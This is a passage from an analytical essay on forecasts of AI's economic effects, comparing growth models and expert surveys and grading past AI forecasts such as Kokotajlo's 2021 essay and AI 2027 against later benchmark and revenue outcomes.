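This is a reasonable estimate of what the AI of 2023 might have added to the economy, but a poor forecast of what later AI will add, because the exposure scores and cost savings he used reflect models of that period. The modest scenario uses nearly the same numbers, 4% of work and a 26% saving, but reaches them by 2030. The extreme scenario raises the share of work more than sixfold and doubles the saving.

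In the extreme scenario, GDP is 32.4% higher than without AI and productivity is 13.4% higher, so productivity explains less than half of the extra GDP. Most of the rest comes from a 56% larger capital stock, because investors build more computers and other equipment to do the automated work. If investors responded less readily to higher returns, the GDP gain could be 21%, and average wages would be 9% lower than without AI instead of 10% higher.

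AI speeds up research very little in this model. A richer economy spends more on research, but new ideas take decades to have their full effect, so by 2030 the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger in the extreme scenario. Korinek and colleagues call their innovation effects a likely lower bound. The model can represent AI greatly accelerating its own development, as *AI 2027* describes, only through its assumptions about capability and savings.

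### Similar capability, different growth

The extreme scenario's 15.4% is growth in a single year, so it cannot be compared directly with the economists' five-year average of 3.3%. If the economy grew by 2% in 2024, average growth from 2025 to 2029 would be about 2.3% in the modest scenario, 3.7% in the substantial scenario and 7.9% in the extreme scenario. The economists' forecast for rapid progress is therefore slightly below the substantial scenario's average.

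Yet the economists were imagining more capable AI than even the extreme scenario assumes. AI affects about 80% of cognitive work and no physical work in the extreme scenario, whereas it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks in Karger and colleagues' rapid scenario.

Slow adoption explains only part of the difference. With rapid progress, economists expected workers to use generative AI for 24% of their hours in 2030, not far below the 30% of work that AI does in the extreme scenario. They also expected total factor productivity to grow by 2.0% a year, compared with 1.2% in their overall forecast, which adds about 4% over five years. By Hulten's theorem, the average saving on AI-assisted work would have to be

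0.04 ÷ (0.6 × 0.24) = 0.28.

The assumed value is 0.30 in the modest scenario and 0.80 in the extreme scenario, in the same logarithmic units. Together, the economists' answers seem to describe AI that is better than people at most tasks but saves little more than the AI of 2023 did in experiments.

This calculation combines medians from separate questions, so few economists may hold exactly this set of views. It also leaves out work that AI does alone, because that work takes no human hours. Counting it would make the implied saving even smaller.

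The forecasts differ less for employment than for unemployment. Economists expected 6% unemployment in 2030 with rapid progress, half the rate in the model's extreme scenario. But they also expected more people to leave the labour force, which the model does not allow. With both effects included, rapid progress lowers the share of adults in work by about 4% relative to the economists' overall forecast. In the model's extreme scenario, employment is about 8% lower than it would be without AI.

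### How bottlenecks limit growth

Hulten's theorem is reliable only for small changes, because it treats each task's share of the economy as fixed. If AI makes legal research almost free, clients will spend a smaller share of their money on it and a larger share on the court appearances that still need a lawyer. Further savings on legal research then add less and less to economic output.

How quickly the gains shrink depends on the elasticity of substitution, which also determined how much the developer gained from faster coding. The table shows how many times larger output could become if AI took over 30% of the work in an economy, ignoring any extra investment.

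| Cost of the automated work | Elasticity 0 (fixed proportions) | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of before | 1.37 | 1.58 | 2.00 |
| One-hundredth of before | 1.42 | 1.88 | 3.98 |
| Free | 1.43 | 2.04 | No limit |

Korinek and colleagues assume an elasticity of 0.5. At that value, making 30% of work free only doubles output, because people still have to do the other 70%.

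Automating more kinds of work raises the limit on output much faster. If different kinds of work are needed in fixed proportions, output could rise tenfold if AI did 90% of the work for free, and a hundredfold if it did 99%. An economy could therefore grow modestly for years while AI takes over one task after another, then much faster as it takes over the last few.

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) works out what happens when no such limits remain. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, unless that work becomes infinitely valuable. Energy and food production are likely examples. Other work is supplementary, so the economy can keep growing even if the amount of it stays fixed. His examples include literature, hospitality and the work of academic economists.

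Restrepo assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every kind of work, including physical work, with a finite amount of computing power, and that computing power will keep growing without limit. Under these assumptions, he proves that AI will eventually do at least part of every kind of bottleneck work. If only people did one kind, it would hold back everything else and become valuable enough to justify the computing power needed to automate it.

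From then on, the contributions of people and computers add together instead of each limiting the other. Leaving out supplementary work that only people do,

output = A × (computing power + human work),

where A is a constant and human work is measured by the computing power needed to replace it. Suppose computers can do the work of 300 million people and there are 100 million human workers. If computing power doubles, the total rises from 400 million to 700 million, or 75%. If it doubles again, the total rises by 86%. Growth in output approaches growth in computing power, while workers' share of income falls from 25% to 14% and then 8%. Wages do not fall to zero, because replacing a person still uses computing power that could do something else.

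Restrepo's model describes the long run and gives no dates. It does not predict that growth will accelerate without limit, even if AI does all the scientific research. If the supply of chips and electricity grew by only 3% a year, the economy would too.

### Can AGI and modest growth coexist?

In the draft essay *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham argues that economists who expect AGI soon should also expect extraordinary growth. He defines AGI as AI that can do every task any person can, including physical tasks through robots. In standard growth models, adding such AI is equivalent to adding workers. He supposes that there are 100 million human-equivalent AIs around 2030, roughly one for each advanced chip, and that the number doubles every year.

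Under the formula Cunningham uses, doubling the labour supply each year would raise GDP by 59% a year, not by a third as he says. The formula gives labour a weight of two-thirds, so doubling it multiplies output by 2^(2/3) = 1.59. Growth would start lower because the United States already has about 170 million workers. In the first year, the combined workforce would rise from 270 million to 370 million, which would increase output by 23%. These figures leave out any extra investment, yet even the first-year figure is more than three times the top of the economists' 80% range.

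He also considers the objection that technologies take decades to spread. Suppose the output that AI makes possible doubles every year, but actual output closes only 3.5% of the gap each year (a half-life of about 20 years). Actual output then grows by 3.5% in the first year, 10% in the second, 21% in the third and 56% in the fifth. Such a delay could explain modest growth just after AGI arrives, but not two decades later.

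Cunningham thinks Karger and colleagues' rapid scenario is close to AGI, and he finds the economists' growth forecasts for it hard to understand. Some people have told him that the forecasts are moderate because AGI might raise or lower GDP. He replies that the pessimistic end of the range should then be lower with rapid progress. The economists' typical 10th percentile for growth to 2030 was higher with rapid progress (1.2%) than overall (1.0%).

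The economists gave reasons for their forecasts that address parts of Cunningham's argument, though they were not responding to him. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey, they expected human labour to remain a bottleneck in some sectors. They noted that power plants, data centres and robot factories take years to build. Several doubted that any developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, since none has. Others mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and the possibility that many people would stop working or society would become unstable.

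The strongest of these replies is that some bottlenecks would remain. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at only "most" tasks, and the bottleneck examples show how much the remaining tasks could limit growth. Construction times are also a good reason to doubt that the number of AI workers would double every year, particularly if they needed robot bodies. Both arguments are convincing for 2030. But by 2050 there would have been another 20 years to automate the remaining tasks and build power plants, so the economists' forecast of 3.5% needs a further explanation.

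The survey asked about growth in 2025–2029 and 2045–2049, so it could have missed a boom in between. One economist, quoted by Bayesian Investor, suggested that AI might raise growth only while industries are adopting it. If a boom ended in 2045, the economy could be much larger but grow at an ordinary rate over the next five years. However, the economists' other answers make a hidden boom unlikely. With rapid progress, they expected median household income to reach $100,000 in 2050 after inflation, only 24% more than in 2023. A large boom would fit that figure only if the typical household received hardly any of the gains.

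Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may also have stayed too close to past growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently. AI has barely affected national productivity so far, so past rates are a sensible starting point for the next few years, but they are a much weaker guide to an economy in which machines do most of the work.

### Every task, every occupation and other wordings

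The wording of a question can change a forecast by decades. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Respondents who were asked when AI would outperform humans at every task gave a median date of 2047. Others were asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and their median date was 2116.

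The two answers are hard to reconcile. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every job. Adoption should not explain the gap, since respondents were told in both questions to consider only what was feasible. Perhaps respondents thinking about whole occupations pictured a surgeon or a teacher and remembered more of what the job involves. They may also have considered adoption despite the instructions.

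The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives dates for a different milestone, AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. These dates are much earlier than 2116, but the question leaves out physical jobs, which include some of the hardest work to automate. The 90th-percentile standard is still demanding for the remaining jobs.

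The dates are also conditional on AI reaching the milestone this century. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that this happens by 2050, 40% between 2050 and 2100, and 20% later or never. If it happens this century, she thinks it is equally likely to come before or after 2050, so she answers "2050" even though she sees a 60% chance that it will take longer. The gap between 2116 and 2050 therefore doesn't show that experts have moved their forecasts forward by 66 years.

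Growth forecasts may also be sensitive to wording. Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults what AI will be able to do by 2030, how much people will use it and how much time it will save. They put each person's answers into their model, and the median result was GDP 8.6% higher than without AI. That implies average growth of about 3.7% a year from 2025 to 2029. The public in Karger and colleagues' survey forecast 2.4% when asked directly for a growth rate. They may have stayed close to past growth rates, while Korinek and colleagues' respondents had no such figure to stay close to because they were never asked for a growth rate. The surveys also took place several months apart with different people, so wording is only one possible reason for the difference.

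## Published forecasts checked against events

Several detailed forecasts about AI can now be checked against events. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote one in 2021 about the years up to 2026. *AI 2027*, which he co-wrote, includes forecasts for 2025, and 421 people answered a survey about what AI would do that year. People grading these forecasts have usually given each set one overall verdict, which mixes claims about capability with claims about revenue, politics and public opinion.

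### The 2021 essay

Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He wrote an imagined history of 2022, then wrote one for 2023 as if the first had come true, and continued this way to 2026. He expected real events to diverge from his story quickly.

In 2025 a reader graded 35 of the essay's predictions for its first three years.

| Year | Correct | Ambiguous or partly correct | Wrong |
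|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The totals here are the sums of the yearly rows. The reader's own totals were 19, 8 and 6, which add up to only 33, and the reader's average score of 1.43 out of 2 is slightly higher than the 1.34 the rows imply. By either count, Kokotajlo got about half of the predictions fully right and about a fifth wrong. His success rate fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, which is unsurprising for predictions made further in advance.

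In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's essay "eerily accurate" but say that its predictions about social impacts were mostly wrong even about the direction. They add that Kokotajlo conceded this on a podcast. A sample of his predictions gives a rough test of their judgement.

| Type | Prediction, with its year | Outcome |
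|---|---|---|
| Capability | Chatbots are fun but erratic (2022) | Correct |
| Capability | AI matches experts at the board game Diplomacy (2025) | Happened in 2022 |
| Capability | Developers make AI work longer before answering, not just bigger (2025) | Correct |
| Capability | AI assistants finally work for serious economic tasks (2026) | Correct |
| Adoption | Growth in chatbot users slows because most likely users already have one (2024) | Wrong |
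| Adoption | Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots regularly (2026) | Too low |
| Value | AI revenue repays training costs within about a year (2023) | Roughly correct |
| Value | AI products have not sped up world economic growth (2026) | Correct so far |
| Social effect | The US and China fight over chips, with export controls (2024) | Began in 2022 |
| Social effect | People mock loners whose only friend is a chatbot (2024) | Partly correct, since many people did befriend chatbots |
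| Social effect | AI propaganda and censorship split the internet into ideological territories (2026) | Wrong |

Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the biggest social prediction in Kokotajlo's essay, but they judge the others too harshly. Kokotajlo foresaw the dispute over chips, and he foresaw people befriending chatbots, which surprised most observers. The mistaken propaganda story takes up much of his account of 2024 and 2026, so a grader who scores every sentence separately will count the same mistake several times.

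In an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Kokotajlo agrees that his forecast about propaganda was basically wrong. He used to attribute this to governments and companies being slower to misuse AI than he feared, but he is no longer sure. He also thinks the effect could be as large as he predicted without anyone having noticed. The persuasion experiments suggest another explanation, which is that AI can change opinions in long conversations, but such conversations are rare.

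He also admits that he expected new chip factories to end the chip shortage in 2024, though most of them were running late. But he denies that he generally overestimates how fast AI spreads, since he underestimated chatbot use and did not expect self-driving cars soon.

Even when Kokotajlo predicted capabilities correctly, he sometimes misjudged how developers would produce them and which ones would be worth paying for. He thought developers would create AI assistants by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they mostly used coding, mathematics and web research. He also thought people would want assistants to play video games with them. He told Collier that he should have done some rough sums, because processing a game's images is expensive and the feature would bring in little revenue.

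### *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025

*AI 2027* contains more numbers, so it is easier to grade. The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It estimated how fast each measure had moved compared with the scenario, where 100% means on schedule and 50% means half as fast. It put the overall pace at about 65%.

| Measure | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
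| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Coding time horizon at 80% success | Authors' central trajectory | 104% of the predicted pace |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 (OpenAI) |

Annualized revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by 12. Of the two capability measures, the SWE-bench score rose by 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13, while the time horizon was on schedule. The time-horizon result depends on which graph is used for comparison, because the pace was only 66% of that predicted in the originally published graph, which contained an error.

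The company's revenue was ahead of the forecast schedule, but its valuation was behind schedule. Revenue measures what customers pay now, while valuation depends on what investors expect the company to earn later.

The worst result was for uplift (how much AI speeds up AI software research), which the authors scored at 17% of the predicted pace. In comments on the blog Second Thoughts, they said this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of what uplift was when the scenario began.

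Suppose forecasters had estimated that AI made research 1.2 times as fast in April 2025 and predicted 1.5 times by the end of the year. They later decide that the true figures were 1.0 and 1.25. The speedup therefore grew by 0.25, close to the 0.3 they predicted. But measured from their original estimate of 1.2, it grew by only 0.05, which is 17% of the prediction. A single score cannot show that they overestimated the level but were nearly right about the rate of change.

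The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. Of 15 individual predictions, 7 were about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. The mean of all 15 is 75% and the median is 84%. The authors preferred to average by category, which gives 58% to 66%, because they consider computing power less informative than what AI can do with it. That is sensible, but someone who used the individual predictions instead could report that *AI 2027* was nearly on schedule.

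### The authors' revisions in 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland's forecasts for a milestone called Automated Coder moved later during 2025 and then earlier again. The milestone is the point at which a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their main reason was faster growth in the AI time horizons that METR measures.

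The later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) regraded the scenario and put its overall pace at 70% to 90%. Some of the increase may be because the update dropped the predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks, including the SWE-bench miss, and for computing power in late 2025.

The forecasters called public concern about AI their biggest predictive error. The survey they had chosen to measure it showed no increase, although they felt that people were talking about AI much more. One reader answered that he trusted the survey more than their impressions, because they mostly hear from people interested in AI. Another suggestion was to leave public concern out of the estimate of AI's pace, since public attention does not make AI improve faster. That is a good argument for grading public concern separately, but removing it from the record would hide the scenario's biggest error.

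Kokotajlo also uses the overall pace to predict capability. If events continue at 75% of the scenario's speed, Automated Coder arrives in mid-2027, and at 60% it arrives in early 2028. Including revenue and valuation in the overall pace weakens this prediction, because strong sales would bring the date for Automated Coder forward even if no model had improved.

*AI 2027* underestimated the leading company's revenue in 2026 but may be close on how much AI speeds up research. According to the AI Futures Project, the scenario has that company reaching annualized revenue of $55 billion in 2026, and AI making software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of the year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was already equivalent to $68 billion a year. METR's best estimate is that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, though METR measured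 something slightly different from what the scenario forecast.

Time horizons seem to be well behind the scenario. At the scenario's speed, they would reach about 120 hours (three working weeks) at 80% success by the end of 2026. In November, public models reached up to 27 hours at 50% success, and their horizon at 80% would be shorter. The true gap may be smaller, because METR used new, harder tasks and companies have stronger unreleased models.

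### A survey of forecasts for 2025

When Ajeya Cotra reviewed her 2025 forecasts on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she found that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks, overestimating nearly all of them, and much too pessimistic about revenue. She had expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $17 billion in December 2025, but the actual figure was about $30.5 billion.

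Her forecasts came from a survey that ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025) describes the survey, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results. Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer.

| Question | Latest value given or known | Median forecast | Outcome | Ranges containing the outcome |
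|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualized revenue of the three companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
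| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

The group as a whole made its largest errors outside capability. It overestimated one benchmark result, underestimated two and was almost exactly right about the other two. Like Cotra, it underestimated revenue, which was nearly twice the median forecast. It also greatly overestimated how much public concern would grow.

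The median forecast for FrontierMath was very accurate, partly by luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best known score jumped from 2% to about 24%. Forecasts made before the announcement were too low on average and those made afterwards were slightly too high, so the errors partly cancelled out.

Cotra notes that her errors ran opposite to the common belief that people underestimate AI's benchmark scores and overestimate how useful it will be. Results from an earlier tournament fit the first half of that belief. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made predictions in 2022, and 38 of those predictions had come due by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate overall. But the institute's *What did forecasters get right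 and wrong* reports that participants underestimated AI's scores on several benchmarks, the superforecasters most of all. By late 2024, forecasters may have learned from such misses, but they had much less data on revenue to learn from.

### Why revenue grew faster than expected

Part of the error came from an outdated starting point. The survey gave the companies' revenue as $4.7 billion, which used an August figure for OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that the total was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. The median forecast of $16 billion implied that revenue would grow by a factor of 3.4, which would have given about $22 billion if applied to $6.4 billion. The outdated figure therefore explains roughly two-fifths of the shortfall.

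Many respondents also applied one growth rate, often two or three times a year, to the three companies together. At the end of 2024, OpenAI had annualized revenue of about $5.5 billion and Anthropic about $0.9 billion. Anthropic's had been growing about tenfold a year. If OpenAI's revenue tripled and Anthropic's grew tenfold, the total would be

3 × 5.5 + 10 × 0.9 = $25.5 billion,

compared with $19.2 billion if both tripled. Forecasting the companies separately would have removed much of the remaining error. The fastest-growing company also makes up more of the total each year, which pushes up the combined growth rate.

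Coding agents probably explain much of Anthropic's growth. The AI Futures Project reports that Claude Code reached annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion in early February 2026, nine months after its release. An agent that works for an hour uses far more computing than a chatbot that answers one question, so a customer can spend much more without adding users. Revenue can therefore grow quickly while most businesses surveyed still report light use of AI.

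Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was almost $17 billion, 12 times that of a year earlier and more than its revenue for the whole first half of the year, according to figures it filed before selling shares to the public (Kitson 2026, *Anthropic posts nearly $17bn in third-quarter revenue*). *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan 2026) reports that revenue rose by about 47% from the previous quarter, after rising by about 144% the quarter before. Extrapolating from one of these growth rates would give a very different forecast for 2027 than extrapolating from the other.

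Cotra's median forecast was that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would together have annualized revenue of $110 billion in December 2026. Anthropic's third-quarter rate alone was more than 60% of that total. She also predicted that METR's longest reported time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, close to the 27 hours METR reported in November.

### What revenue does not show

Anthropic's revenue is a poor guide to its profits. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports a net loss of $104 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of the year. An accounting charge related to financing made up $94 billion of that loss, so the net loss greatly overstates what it cost to run the business. But AP also reports that Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after an operating profit in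 the second, and that the company mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts.

Anthropic has also committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure. The $70 billion due in the next 12 months is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that the total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated payments for computing. These commitments amount to a forecast of future demand, and an error in that forecast would be expensive.

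Revenue is also only an indirect measure of what buyers gain, since a company may first buy a product to experiment or to copy its competitors. Renewals would be better evidence, because by then the customer has some experience with the product.

An AI company's revenue can grow rapidly without visibly raising national productivity. Anthropic's revenue of $68 billion a year is about 0.2% of US GDP. Even if all its customers were American and every dollar they spent produced two dollars of extra output, US GDP would be only about 0.4% higher.

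In an exchange on Second Thoughts, Kokotajlo, Lifland and the blog's author agree on the revenue figures but draw different conclusions from them. Kokotajlo argues that revenue is closely related to what AI can do in practice. Lifland adds that stories about companies struggling to use AI should count for little against the growth in revenue. The blog's author replies that revenue, though extremely high for a young technology, is extremely low for systems as capable as their benchmark scores suggest. Both sides can be right, because Kokotajlo and Lifland are comparing revenue with past forecasts, while the blog's author is comparing it with capability.

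### Problems with grading forecasts

Vague predictions are easier to get right and harder to grade. The reader who graded the 2021 essay counted "the hype is building" as a prediction for 2022. The same reader rated Kokotajlo's claim that hype would fade in 2024 as growth in chatbot users slowed among the worst misses, but another reader thought it was completely right. Lifland says in the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but specific ones are useful even when individually unlikely. A fair comparison between forecasters would therefore have to reward precision as well as accuracy.

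Graders also have a lot of discretion. The annual State of AI Report predicted that early enforcement of the EU's AI Act would be softer than anticipated. The report's website marks this prediction as partly correct. *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* says the report's 2025 edition had marked it as wrong, but adds that one could argue otherwise. The report's prediction that investment in humanoid robots would trail off was easier to grade as wrong, because investment rose from $1.4 billion to $3 billion.

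Some forecasts can't be graded because the measure they depend on is discontinued. The 2025 survey included a question on whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI removed that category from its safety framework in April 2025.

The survey's 421 respondents provide less evidence than a sample of that size normally would. AI Digest recruited them mainly through X and its newsletter, and half expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. They also all saw the same outdated revenue figure, which led many of them to make the same error. Each question had only one outcome, so the 58% of revenue ranges that contained the answer show how many respondents allowed for one surprising year, but not how well they would do over many years.

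Accuracy on benchmarks is also weak evidence of who is right about the long run. Respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 predicted benchmarks as well as the others did. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* points out that respondents were about right on benchmarks and had a median date of 2030 for human-level AI, which would "naively" suggest that AI is on track for 2030. Some people expect human-level AI later because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to real work, and a correct benchmark forecast cannot show that they are wrong.

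Finally, people tend to remember forecasts that came true. Suppose 100 people each make ten yes-or-no predictions by tossing a coin. On average, about one of them will get at least nine right, and that person may become famous for it. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right" in the 2021 essay, then listed several exceptions.

Luck alone is unlikely to explain the essay's accuracy, because few people wrote anything as detailed in 2021 and many of its predictions were much harder to guess than a coin toss. But readers who found the essay through its reputation for accuracy should expect its author's next forecasts to do somewhat worse. *AI 2027* is a better test in this respect, because it became famous before anyone knew how its predictions would turn out.
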